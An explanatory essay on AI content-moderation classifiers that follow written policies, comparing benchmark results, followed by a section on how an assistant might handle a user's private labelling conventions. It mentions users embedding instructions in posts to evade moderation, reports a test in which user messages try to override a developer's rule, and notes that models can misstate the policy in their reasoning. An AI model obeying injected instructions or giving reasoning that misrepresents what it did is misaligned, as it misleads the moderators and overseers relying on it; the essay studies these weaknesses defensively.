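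OpenAI tested whether the models could apply several policies to the same text at once, counting an answer as correct only if every decision was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the models from which OpenAI made them, according to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Scores below one half sound poor, but the test is demanding. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right about each policy 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time. (OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies.)

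The company also lists limitations. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and reasoning about every post is slow and expensive. The model can also misstate the policy in its written reasoning, so a customer can't treat that reasoning as proof that the model followed it.

Good scores on a familiar policy don't show that a model will follow an unfamiliar one. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested this with 265 images and 28 policies. Nearly every image was acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. For instance, a policy for medical education might permit nudity that a policy for family websites would block. The researchers calculated a policy-shift score that rewards a model only for handling such reversals correctly. The table compares it with F1, a common measure that combines how many violations a model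 finds with how many of its alarms are right:

| Model | F1 | Policy-shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The small Qwen model had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never reversed its decision when the policy was reversed. It was evidently responding to the image without using much of the policy. The same weakness is hidden in text experiments that use default labels.

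Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on pairs of prompts with the same image, one with a policy that forbids it and one with a policy that permits it. Let s₁ and s₂ be the model's scores for blocking the image under the forbidding and permitting policies. One part of the training penalises the model by

max(0, g − (s₁ − s₂)),

where g is the gap the researchers want between the scores. If g is 2 and the scores are 1.5 and 1.0, the penalty is 1.5. The model can't reduce this penalty by becoming stricter or more lenient overall, because that would move both scores together. It has to respond to the policy. The trained model did less well on ordinary accuracy with policies it hadn't trained on, where it scored 69.9% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3%.

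A customer could also supply past decisions as examples instead of written rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on posts from the social network Bluesky. On a random sample of about 1,000 posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 achieved a best F1 of 0.60 with written rules and 0.59 with examples. Reviewers had judged only 2.7% of those posts unsafe, so a few posts either way could change which method scored higher. Examples cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini and slowed an open model to less than a sixth of its speed, partly because they included images.

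Training a model on one fixed set of rules seems to make it harder to redirect. On the same sample, Llama Guard, Meta's safety model, had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The general-purpose model it was built from reached 0.44 with that policy.

Customers don't have full control even over an adaptable classifier. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) points out that a community's rules rank below the provider's own instructions in a general-purpose model, which is supposed to apply the community's rules only where the two are compatible. The paper also mentions that people may try to evade moderation by writing instructions into their posts.

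OpenAI's results suggest that models specialised in following policies do face this risk. In one test, the developer's message forbade a certain phrase and the user's message tried to get the model to produce it. The larger safeguard model resisted 79% of the time, compared with 91% for its parent model, and the smaller one resisted 44%, compared with 66%. OpenAI doesn't recommend these models for chat and hasn't explained the decline. Resistance still matters in moderation, because the models read text from strangers, some of whom will want a particular verdict.

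A classifier that follows any written policy will also follow a bad one. A company could define serious threats as acceptable, and the model might apply that definition accurately. An auditor who can obtain the policy will know what "acceptable" meant, but will have much less to inspect if the convention exists only as a few examples in a chat.

### What an assistant can do

The least intrusive response is to restate the convention, for example "I'll put messages that need an answer today under 'cold'." This takes one sentence and lets the user correct a misunderstanding before it affects a hundred messages. It also states the rule in the conversation, which could help later, since models tend to favour recent evidence. However, restating a rule doesn't reveal its purpose, and someone using the convention to hide threats would confirm it.

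An assistant can also ask what the labels are for. Whether to do so depends on the possible harm as well as its probability. If p is the probability that a label will mislead someone, L the resulting loss and c the cost of interrupting the user, asking is worthwhile when

pL > c,

provided that the answer would prevent the harm. Suppose c is 1. For "cold", with p at 0.02 and L at 10, the expected loss is 0.2, and the assistant should just follow the rule. For threats labelled "friendly", p might be only 0.002, but if L is 10,000, the expected loss is 20. Even if half of the people hiding something lied successfully, asking would still prevent a loss of 10. (The values are invented, and realistic ones would be hard to obtain.)

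Asking "Will anyone else use these labels?" is usually more useful than asking "Why do you want this?" The first question is easier to answer and less accusing, and the answer also determines whether a harmless convention could mislead someone by accident.

If other people will use the labels, the assistant can keep the ordinary label alongside the private one. A spreadsheet might have one column with the user's "cold" and another with "urgent", or a note at the top that explains the rule. This removes nearly all the risk when a convention only renames things. If the convention changes a standard, the second column shows where the user's judgement differs from the usual one. The column would also stop a user from hiding threats, unless the user deleted it.

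The ordinary label depends on the model's own judgement, which can be wrong. With reclaimed slurs, for example, a second column might mark affectionate messages as abusive and pass that mistake on to more people. The assistant should also add the column openly, because secretly keeping a second set of labels would deceive the user.

Declining the convention makes sense when the messages appear to contain a serious threat and someone will rely on the labels' ordinary meaning. The assistant can decline to call the messages "friendly" and still sort them. A meaningless name such as "kip" is safer than a false one because a colleague will know to ask what it means instead of assuming they already know. But in the apartment building, the staff open only messages marked "hostile", so they would also miss threats filed under "kip". There the assistant would have to insist on a label that the staff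 act on or leave the sorting to someone else.
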